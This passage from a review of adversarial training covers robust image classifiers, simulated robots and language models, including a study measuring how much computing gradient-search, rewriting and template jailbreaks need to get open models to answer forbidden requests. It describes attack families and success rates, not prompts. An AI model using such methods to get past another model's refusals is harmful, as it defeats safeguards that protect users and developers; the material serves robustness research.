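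### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to remove the shortage of images by generating them. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, attacking the pictures as they went, and fitted a formula for the loss on new images. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, it is

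$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the network, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays.

Since the researchers attack every picture, $D$ also counts the attacked inputs that the network learns from. The payoff $-L$ rises with $D$, but its second derivative is $-\beta(\beta+1)B/D^{\beta+2}$, which is negative. So each additional attacked picture improves the network by less than the one before. This concavity is partly built in, because Bartoldson and colleagues chose the shape of the formula beforehand, following research on language models. However, the formula predicted results for two picture generators that they had left out when fitting it.

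According to the formula, the ceiling for robust accuracy is about 90%. Reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues used their formula to find more efficient settings and, with a much larger training run, raised the record from about 71% to 73.71%.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to the attacked images rather than the network. The record-setting network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack, and three members of the research team labelled those attacked images themselves. Their average accuracy across the full test set was 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now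 seemed to show something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the finding undermines the test's assumption that changing each pixel by at most 8 leaves the correct label unchanged. This usually holds for a weak network, which an attacker can fool with meaningless patterns, but the attacker sometimes has to change what the picture shows to fool a strong one.

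The 73.71% result is the best for CIFAR-10 at strength 8 on RobustBench, the list by Croce and colleagues. A rival method, MeanSparse, is second there with 73.10%, although *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for it. *VanillaBench* also reports that MeanSparse networks have the top results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 44.78% at strength 8, and on ImageNet, with 62.12% at strength 4. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures may be a little high, since its CIFAR-10 figure is higher than RobustBench's. The newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024.

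When attack strength rises from 0 to 8 on CIFAR-10, the leading network loses 20 points of accuracy, compared with 38 for MadryLab's network from 2019, which is a large gain in robustness. But the ranking uses only one attack strength above 0, and two measurements per network aren't enough to tell whether any of these networks has a convex response.

### Language models and the cost of an attack

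For language models, computing can take the place of ε. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plotted the share of forbidden requests that an attacker gets a model to answer against the average computing spent on each request. They tested ten open models with three types of attack:

- **Gradient search** looks for a string of text to add to the request, and needs access to a model's weights.
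- **Rewriting** uses a second language model to rephrase the request after each refusal.
- **Templates** wrap the request in ready-made text, chosen at random.

Each attack had up to ten attempts at each of 200 forbidden requests, and another language model judged the answers. These are the success rates after ten attempts:

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
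| Tulu 3, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| after training on preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| after training on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Tulu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They trained the base model first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better, and finally with rewards for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The first stage made the model much harder to attack, raising the computing needed for templates to succeed on half the requests from 9 trillion operations to 52 trillion. The later stages undid much of that gain, lowering the figure to 41 trillion and then 26 trillion.

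Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers can displace careful refusals. The results show that later training for other purposes can remove resistance a model already had. A developer who tests for that resistance only once, before the last stage, could easily miss the loss. The results don't show that exposure to attacks weakened the model, because none of the stages was adversarial training in the strict sense.

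Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is closer to an adversarially trained model, because its developers gave Qwen3-4B additional safety training on hostile prompts written in ordinary language. After this training, rewriting attacks succeeded on 75% of requests, down from 98%. The success rate of template attacks fell by only three percentage points, and on a second set of requests it rose by one. The computing that template attacks needed to reach a 50% success rate increased by roughly a fifth on both sets.

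Gradient search succeeded against the safety-trained model 67% of the time, compared with 36% for the original model. On the second set of requests, the rates were 63% and 28%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because gradient search produces strings unlike anything in the safety training, which makes it a question of transfer to held-out attacks. Against rewriting, the original model resists better when the attack budget is small, but the safety-trained model resists better when the budget is larger. Testing only at a small budget would therefore have favored the original model, which is the wrong choice for anyone facing a persistent attacker.

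The comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute compute figures. By the paper's formula, a single reading by the judging model should take about 32 trillion operations, yet the reported total for template attacks to succeed on half of the requests to the base model is only 9 trillion. The attacks also didn't adapt to each model's defences, and a determined attacker would make more than ten attempts.

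### Why a levelling-off risk curve is not a benefit

An attacker's success rate can't rise above 100%, so its curve must eventually level off as attacks get stronger. The share of forbidden requests that the model still refuses therefore falls quickly at first and then more slowly. This makes the payoff convex even if the model neither learns nor gains anything.

Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, whatever happened before. The chance that the model is still holding out after $K$ attempts is $(1-p)^K$, which is convex in $K$ for any $p$ between 0 and 1. Compare a weak model with a strong one:

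| Attempts | Weak model ($p = 20\%$) | Strong model ($p = 2\%$) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 81.7% |
| **Jensen gap** | **+22.6 points** | **+0.5 points** |

The weak model has the larger gap because most of its failures happen early, but it does worse than the strong model at every number of attempts.

With a different horizontal axis, the bend can disappear. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot risk against the average computing actually spent, and an attacker stops spending once an attempt succeeds. If each attempt costs $c$, the average spending per request after up to $K$ attempts is

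$$C = c\left[1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{K-1}\right] = \frac{c}{p}\left[1-(1-p)^K\right]$$

The last bracket is the attacker's success rate, so success rises in direct proportion to average spending. The invented models' payoffs, which were convex when plotted against the number of attempts, are straight lines when plotted against average spending, and their gaps are zero. The curve bends on this axis if some requests are harder than others, because the attacker succeeds on the easy ones first and then spends on the hard ones.

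A risk curve can also level off well below 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran gradient search on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tried the resulting strings on the larger Qwen3-8B. The success rate on the larger model rose quickly and then leveled off at about 15%, because more searching fitted the strings to the small model without making them much more effective on the larger one. This limit is useful, at least against an attacker who can't search on the larger model directly. It makes Qwen3-8B robust to this one kind of attack, but the attacks didn't improve the model.

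## Testing performance on inputs nobody attacked

If training on attacks does more than make a model harder to attack, the model should also do better on unaltered inputs. Image classifiers trained on attacks usually do worse on these inputs. But researchers have found exceptions in image recognition, language understanding and simulated robots, and these are the best evidence so far that a model can gain from attacks.

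### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Every input belongs to a class $y$, which is +1 or −1, and consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

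The strong feature $x_1$ matches the class with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its average is shifted slightly, by $\eta$, toward the class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature indicates the right class only about 51% of the time, but the average of all of them is right 99.9% of the time, because averaging removes most of the noise. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

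Mixing strong and weak features doesn't get around the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error on clean inputs is $\delta$, an attacker of this strength can hold its robust accuracy to at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 95%, that is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

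The factor of 19 comes from inputs that the classifier can't tell apart. An attacked input of class +1 with a correct strong feature and flipped weak features looks just like a clean input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Whenever the classifier gets the attacked input right, it gets the clean look-alike wrong. These attacked inputs make up 95% of all attacked inputs, which is 19 times their look-alikes' 5% share of clean inputs, so the classifier can gain a lot of robust accuracy by giving up a little clean accuracy.

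In this problem, ordinary training gives a linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it 95% on both. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robustness requires extra data. Here it also requires giving up some clean accuracy, which more data can't restore because the result already assumes full knowledge of how the inputs are generated.

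People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise photographs accurately and tiny changes to the pixels don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle patterns that people ignore. They also found something like their invented problem in real images of handwritten digits, where an ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely related to the answer, while an adversarially trained one gave those pixels none. Training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, without any attacks.

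### How large the loss is

Among MadryLab's CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 81.6% as the attack dose rose. To see how typical this is, Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, a published accuracy was available for an ordinary network of exactly the same design:

| Images and attack limit | Models | Average change in clean accuracy | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
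| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel | 41 | −7.9 points | −15.8 to −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel | 10 | −14.0 points | −21.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet, 4 per pixel | 30 | −8.5 points | −20.5 to +0.4 |

Only one of the 90 adversarially trained models beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points. Even that lead may not be real, because Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe and left out the results of an improved one.

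This isn't a controlled experiment, because different teams trained the two networks in each pair. Some of the robust models also had extra training data, which would make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. The developers chose attack doses to score well on robustness, so the table can't show what a small dose does to clean accuracy.

Recent work has made the loss of clean accuracy much smaller on CIFAR-10. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training on a mixture of clean images and images attacked at several strengths. Doubling the weight on clean images raised clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% for a ResNet-18 and from 94.2% to 94.6% for a larger WideResNet. The ordinary versions of these networks in Bunzel's list score 93.0% and 96.0%, although with different training recipes. Robust accuracy at strength 8 rose slightly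 for the smaller network, to 44.9%, and fell from 48.3% to 46.6% for the larger one.

On an easy task, adversarial training can cause almost no loss of clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports 99.48% clean accuracy on MNIST digits for an ordinary network and 99.46% for an adversarially trained one, a difference of about two images in 10,000. The paper cautions that all its models may be too close to 100% for a loss to show.

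### Whether more data removes the loss

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) traces part of the loss in accuracy to a shortage of data. It proposes robust self-training, in which developers train an ordinary model on the labelled data, use it to label many new inputs, and then adversarially train a second model on all the data. The paper proves that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise, and tests the method on CIFAR-10.

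The proof is consistent with the example of the strong and weak features. In noise-free regression, one rule is both perfectly accurate and robust, and the learner needs only more data to find it, whereas no such rule exists in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Whether more data would help with photographs therefore depends on how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from patterns that a small attack can flip, which nobody has measured directly.

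The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on a small number of images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the gain shrank and then became a loss. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* mentions an analysis of weak attackers in which the loss first grows with more data and later disappears, which would fit both findings. Even where the loss disappears, the adversarially trained model only matches the ordinary one.

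### Separate statistics for attacked images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, got an actual gain on ImageNet. They suspected that the usual loss came from batch normalisation, which during training rescales values using averages from the current batch. Attacked images produce different averages from clean ones, so a mixed batch yields statistics that suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers:

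1. Take a batch of clean photographs and attack them, running the network with the extra set of normalisation layers.
2. Run the clean photographs through the main set and the attacked ones through the extra set. All the other weights are shared.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, developers throw the extra set away. These are the clean accuracies of four networks on ImageNet:

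| Network | Ordinary training | Clean and attacked images, one set | AdvProp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

The middle column is the important control, because those networks were also trained on clean and attacked images but had only one set of normalisation layers. Another test used EfficientNet-B7, the largest of eight networks in a more efficient family. It reached 84.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 85.2% with AdvProp. When Xie and colleagues ran the AdvProp version on clean photographs with the extra normalisation layers, it reached only 83.3%. So the same shared weights can do better or worse than an ordinary network, depending on which normalisation layers are used.

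The gain was larger on difficult photographs. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on a set of unaltered pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, such as pictures of objects in fog or partly hidden. The smallest network in the family gained only 0.4 points on the same set.

Two sets of layers aren't always necessary. EfficientNet-B7 still reached 85.1% accuracy with a single set. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a strong network and a mild attack, which could change each pixel by at most 4, compared with 16 in earlier studies. The ResNets lost accuracy under the same attack, so the design of the network seems to matter as well.

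AdvProp costs about seven times as much computing as ordinary training, though. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, tested what happens on ResNet-50 when the budget is equal:

| Training method | Computing | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7 | 77.0% |
| The same, with a seventh of the training | 1 | 66.8% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3 | 77.5% |
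| The same, with a third of the training | 1 | 73.9% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% |

Shortening AdvProp's training without changing anything else made the network less accurate than ordinary training did. Fast AdvProp recovers some of the gain by attacking only a fifth of the images, with a single step, and by reusing the attack's calculations to update the weights. Its lead of 0.3 points amounts to about 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. A lead that small would be weak evidence if it came from one network, but Mei and colleagues also found gains for networks of other sizes.

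The table doesn't include an ordinary network that used three or seven times the computing, such as a larger one. Xie and colleagues provide a partial comparison. An ordinary EfficientNet-B8, which is larger than B7, reached 84.8%, while B7 with AdvProp reached 85.2%.

### Attacks without labels

Any small disturbance during training might help a model, whether or not it is an attack. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, ran the control that separates the two. Their method penalises a network if a small change to an input can alter its prediction much:

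$$R(x) = \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} D\left[\,p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x + r)\,\right]$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the network's set of predicted probabilities for input $x$, $r$ is the change, and $D$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so developers can also apply the penalty to unlabelled images.

Finding the worst $r$ takes a small trick. When $r$ is zero the predictions are identical, so $D$ is at its minimum and its gradient points nowhere. For small changes,

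$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Miyato and colleagues take a tiny step in a random direction $d$ and compute the gradient there, which is proportional to $Hd$. Multiplying by $H$ turns $d$ toward the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. They then stretch the result to length ε. Repeating the step brought no substantial improvement, and the whole method costs at most three times as much as ordinary training.

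In the control, they left $r$ random. These are the error rates on clean test images:

| Training data | Ordinary | Random change | Worst-case change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 60,000 labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | | 18.56% | 14.87% |

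With all the labels, random changes produced 57% of the improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. Searching for the worst change produced the rest. The search helped most when labels were scarce. On MNIST, it beat random changes by 5.5 points with 100 labels, 0.3 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 60,000.

The networks trained by Miyato and colleagues became more accurate, unlike the CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison. One likely reason is that the researchers chose ε for accuracy rather than defence. On MNIST, they chose the settings that gave the fewest errors on clean validation images.

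### Language, sound and robots

Language models have also improved at ordinary tasks after training on attacks. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) attacked the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, instead of editing the text, because changing a word can change the correct answer. A user who can only type cannot make such a change, so this attack is useful only for training.

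FreeLB searches for a harmful change in several small steps. It also computes a weight update at each step, then applies the average of these updates. The model therefore learns from the weaker attacks along the way as well as the final one.

Zhu and colleagues applied this while fine-tuning models on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The overall test score of BERT-base, a small model, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. The score of the stronger RoBERTa-large rose from 88.5 to 88.8, but the higher score came from seven models voting together, so it is weak evidence about a single model.

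Repeated runs on the development data are more informative. With adversarial training, RoBERTa-large's median score over five runs rose from 67.6 to 71.1 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task with 8,500 training examples. On two tasks with over 350,000 examples each, its scores were only about 0.4 points above the published ones. Here too, attacks seem to help most when data is limited, although the score rose just 0.7 points on a task with 3,700 examples.

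Some of the gains didn't carry over to new questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, FreeLB raised accuracy on the development questions by 1.25 points over the team's own baseline. On the test questions, it scored 72.2%, compared with a published 72.1% for the ordinary model. The main experiments also lacked a control that changed the embeddings randomly, which is a serious gap given how much random changes achieved on images.

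*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that moderate adversarial training improved two kinds of classifier on clean recordings. The researchers tried several attack doses on a validation set and kept the one that helped consistently, so they too chose the dose for accuracy.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk, hop or swim while a second program learned to knock them off balance, for example by applying forces to a walking robot's feet. They alternated between training the robot's policy and training the attacker, keeping the other fixed each time.

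For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies against an attacker and another 50 with an ordinary method, using different random starting points. Then they tested the policies without the attacker. On four tasks, the policies trained against an attacker earned a higher average reward than the ordinary ones. On a fifth, balancing a pole on a cart, both methods did about equally well because the task was easy.

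Fifty runs per task is good evidence that the difference wasn't luck. But the ordinary policies were trained without any pushes, so the comparison doesn't show whether a trained attacker helps more than random pushes would. Training the attacker also took simulated experience that the ordinary method didn't use.

### Transfer to new tasks

Training on attacked images can also improve what a network learns for later use, even when it makes the network worse at its original task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks on ImageNet at ten attack doses, including zero, where the dose is the maximum length of the change to an image. They then froze each network except for its last layer, and trained a new last layer to classify different pictures. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 on clean images.

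| Attack dose | ImageNet | Transfer to CIFAR-10 | Transfer to cat and dog breeds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 92.9% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 94.2% | 76.7% |

Going from no attacks to a dose of 3 cost 13 points on ImageNet and added 15 points on CIFAR-10. From the unrounded accuracies, the slopes (in points per unit of dose) and the Jensen gaps (in points) are:

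| | ImageNet | Transfer to CIFAR-10 | Transfer to breeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slope, 0 to 0.5 | −5.3 | +23.0 | −2.7 |
| Slope, 0.5 to 1 | −5.5 | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| Slope, 1 to 3 | −3.8 | +1.0 | −2.7 |
| Slope, 3 to 5 | −3.4 | −0.3 | −2.9 |
| **Gap, 0, 0.5 and 1** | **−0.05** | **−4.87** | **−0.19** |
| **Gap, 1, 3 and 5** | **+0.45** | **−1.26** | **−0.28** |

On CIFAR-10, the first half-unit of dose provides most of the benefit. Further increases help less and less, and eventually do harm.

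ImageNet accuracy falls with every increase in dose in this table, but it falls slightly more slowly at high doses, which makes the gap positive. Salman and colleagues trained four network designs, so this calculation can be repeated for each. Seven of the eight ImageNet gaps are positive, though some are too small to distinguish from chance. All eight CIFAR-10 gaps are negative. Someone looking only for convexity would therefore choose ImageNet accuracy, which the attacks lowered, over CIFAR-10 accuracy, which they raised.

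The breed results show that the benefit depends on the new task. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, and the researchers had to enlarge them to ImageNet size. The enlarged pictures lack fine detail, so a network does well by relying on coarse shapes, which small attacks can't easily disturb. Telling cat and dog breeds apart may require the fine detail that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore.

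Salman and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the pictures from all the other datasets to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. This blurring reversed the ranking on the breed pictures, where the ordinary network got 54.0% and the one trained at a dose of 3 got 69.4%. They consider the explanation likely but not settled.

Averaged over ten trials, their best robust networks matched or beat the best ordinary ones on all 12 datasets. They picked the dose with one set of trials and measured accuracy with another, so a lucky result in the first set wouldn't inflate the reported accuracy. However, the results for the widest of the four network designs are suspicious. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 jumps from 79.8% to 89.9% at a dose of only 0.01, which is far too small to count as an attack on a full-size photograph. It also improves abruptly at that dose on several other datasets. Something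 else about its training may have differed, or the ordinary version may have turned out unusually badly. On pictures of food and of scenes, only this design shows a clear advantage for the robust networks.

The advantage is also much smaller when developers retrain the whole network for the new task, as they often do. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network then reaches 98.7% accuracy and the best ordinary one 97.7%. On flowers and on cat and dog breeds, the ordinary networks are slightly ahead.

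### Small doses

EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network that Xie and colleagues tested, shows hormesis, the benefit from small doses that Falkenstein sees behind most of Taleb's examples. B7 doesn't, at least within the range they tried:

| Attack limit per pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

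B0 does best at the smallest limit and ends up below its starting point as the limit rises. B7 keeps improving, reaching 85.3% at a limit of 6. Xie and colleagues think small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong attacks. The attacks also took more search steps as the limit rose, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

Transfer to CIFAR-10 is also hormetic, peaking at a dose of 3. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable for the simulated robots, and that an attacker with unlimited strength could stop a robot from learning anything. Plain adversarial training shows little sign of a useful small dose on ImageNet itself. Salman and colleagues found a gain in clean accuracy of at most 0.3 percentage points at any dose.

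As in the earlier exercise example, the response is concave around the best dose. For B0, the gap around a limit of 1 is −0.25 points. B7 has no peak in the table, but its gap around a limit of 2 is −0.15 points, because the first unit of dose brought most of the gain. The published accuracies are rounded to a tenth of a point, so these gaps are approximate.

### Regularisation and data augmentation

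Much of the gain could come from regularisation, meaning methods that stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. One common form is data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated photographs. Adversarial training is similar because attacked images are also altered copies of training examples.

Several of the results fit this explanation. Attacks helped most when data was scarce, which is when a model is most likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. AdvProp helped large networks more than small ones, and large networks can memorise more. Random changes, which involve no attacker, produced about half of the improvement that Miyato and colleagues measured.

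Random changes spread their effect over all directions, including thousands to which the network is already insensitive. An attack finds the direction in which the network is most sensitive, and training then corrects that one. This is still regularisation, but unlike training on rotated photographs, it targets the network's own weaknesses.

Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations such as rotating and shearing. They started from networks with only basic augmentation:

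| Added to basic training | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AutoAugment | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| AdvProp | +0.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Both | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |

Ordinary augmentation worked better than attacks for the small network, and adding attacks to it lowered accuracy, at least at the attack limit of 4 used in this comparison. For the large network, attacks helped more than AutoAugment, and most of their benefit remained when the two were combined. In a similar comparison for transfer, Salman and colleagues found that robust networks did better on every dataset they tried than networks trained on pictures with altered textures, a form of augmentation meant to make networks rely on shape.

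A better network design can reduce error more than the worst-case penalty does. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Miyato and colleagues, the penalty cut the error of a deliberately ordinary network from 6.67% to 5.81%. DenseNet, a more advanced design of the time, had already reached 3.46% without the penalty.

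## Testing protection against unfamiliar attacks

Some models did better on ordinary inputs after training on attacks. If that training also taught them something general about resisting attacks, it should protect them against methods it didn't include. This would still be robustness by Taleb's standard, because the attacks would only do less damage to the model's performance. But it would be far more useful than protection against known attacks alone, since real attackers can choose methods the developers never thought of.

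### How to run the test

To test protection against unfamiliar attacks, researchers have to leave a whole family of attacks out of training and then test the model on that family. If a developer trains a model on 900 role-play jailbreaks and tests it on 100 more of them that it hasn't seen, the result shows whether the model now resists role-play. Even a good result is weak evidence that the model resists translated requests or requests disguised as computer code.

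The tester should also know the defence and adapt the attacks to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes adaptive attacks that defeated twelve published defences for language models.

The third requirement is a comparison model that had similar training without attacks. A language model trained to refuse plainly worded harmful requests may already resist many jailbreaks, and that resistance shouldn't be attributed to attack training.

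When a test uses several families of attack, their strengths also need to be comparable. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) suggest choosing a range of strengths for each family. Training at the weakest setting should barely reduce accuracy, and the strongest setting should either reduce it a lot or alter the images enough to confuse people. When the researchers deliberately broke this rule, two of their attacks looked stronger than they were.

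### Different ways of altering an image

Kang and colleagues trained each network against one type of attack, using 100 classes of ImageNet, and tested it against five. The first limited the change to each pixel, the second limited the overall length of the change, and the third limited the sum of all the changes. The fourth applied its limit to the picture's JPEG encoding. The fifth, elastic deformation, warped the picture by moving its pixels.

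Training against strong warping generally made networks better at resisting it but worse at resisting everything else. Training against attacks of limited length worked better. Those networks did slightly worse against per-pixel attacks than networks trained on per-pixel attacks, but better against all the other types. How far protection spreads therefore depends a lot on the attack used in training. The researchers weren't confident that their search had found the worst deformations, so a weak training attack may partly explain the warping result.

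Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found similarly uneven transfer on CIFAR-10. These are robust accuracies, some of them worked out from the published averages:

| Attack used in training | Small change to every pixel | Limited sum of changes | Rotation and shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Small change to every pixel | 71% | 19% | 9% |
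| Limited sum of changes | 53% | 66% | |
| Rotation and shift | 0% | | 83% |

An attack that limits the total change across all pixels can still change a few pixels a lot. Training against this attack gave substantial protection against small changes to every pixel, but training against those small changes gave much less protection against this attack. Training on rotations gave no protection against small pixel changes.

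An attacker can make an unfamiliar attack by combining two that a network was trained to resist. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image with two methods and trained on whichever did more damage. When both methods changed pixels, the network withstood the worse of the two on 61.1% of test images. A network that resisted each attack as well as one trained on that attack alone could have reached 66.2%. A network trained on pixel changes and rotations was 65.7% accurate against the worse of the two, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change.

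Some conflict between attacks is unavoidable in a problem invented by Tsipras and colleagues. An attacker who changes every number by 0.06 reverses the many weak features but not the strong one. An attacker who may change the numbers by a total of 2 reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones unchanged.

Now take an input of class +1 and reverse its weak features, then take an input of class −1 and reverse its strong feature. Both results have a strong feature that usually indicates +1 and weak features that lean toward −1. Statistically they are identical, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a classifier's error rates under the two attacks, it follows that

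$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

A model that always gives the same answer does just as well. More data or a larger network can't help, because the best feature against one attacker is the worst against the other. The conflict is evidently less extreme for photographs, since the combined CIFAR-10 network lost only about five points.

Protection can also seem to transfer to other attacks when it doesn't. On MNIST, a network trained against small changes to every pixel seemed to resist other pixel attacks when the attacker followed gradients. Tramèr and Boneh then tried attacks that don't use gradients. With a limit on the total length of the change, the network's accuracy was only 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended one. Its first layer output zero for any pixel dimmer than a threshold. Most of the picture is black, so small changes there had no effect, and the gradient didn't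 show that larger ones would.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that measures protection against unfamiliar attacks and includes four newly designed ones. The defences of the time gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on.

Evidence from a later version of the benchmark is mixed. Max Kaufmann and colleagues, who published that version, found that ordinary adversarial training could improve resistance to its attacks. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned an ImageNet network against pixel attacks and tested it on 18 held-out attacks from the benchmark. Some saved versions of the network improved, but most versions from most training runs were easier to attack than before fine-tuning. They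 gave the network only one pass of this training, after planting hidden faults in it, so the result may not apply to networks trained on attacks from the start.

### Blur, noise and other natural damage

Blur, fog and sensor noise are also unfamiliar to an adversarially trained network, but unlike attacks, they aren't chosen to do the most harm. They are closer than attacks to the volatility in Taleb's theory.

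Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that adversarial training improves accuracy on pictures with common corruptions if the attack dose is well chosen. The useful doses are smaller than the ones developers use for defence. Adversarial training also worked better than training with random noise, the important control here. Networks trained with noise tended to specialise in the noise level they had seen. Adversarial training also added to the benefit of several kinds of data augmentation.

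This is some of the better evidence that training on attacks can teach a network something that applies beyond those attacks, but the results are averages over many kinds of damage. Tramèr and Boneh point to earlier work in which no classifier did best on every type of corruption, so a network's average can rise even if it gets worse on, say, one type of blur.

### Superhuman Go programs

A robust AI should be easy to build for Go. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and good play already means beating an opponent. Go has no built-in conflict between ordinary and robust performance like the one Tsipras and colleagues found for classifiers.

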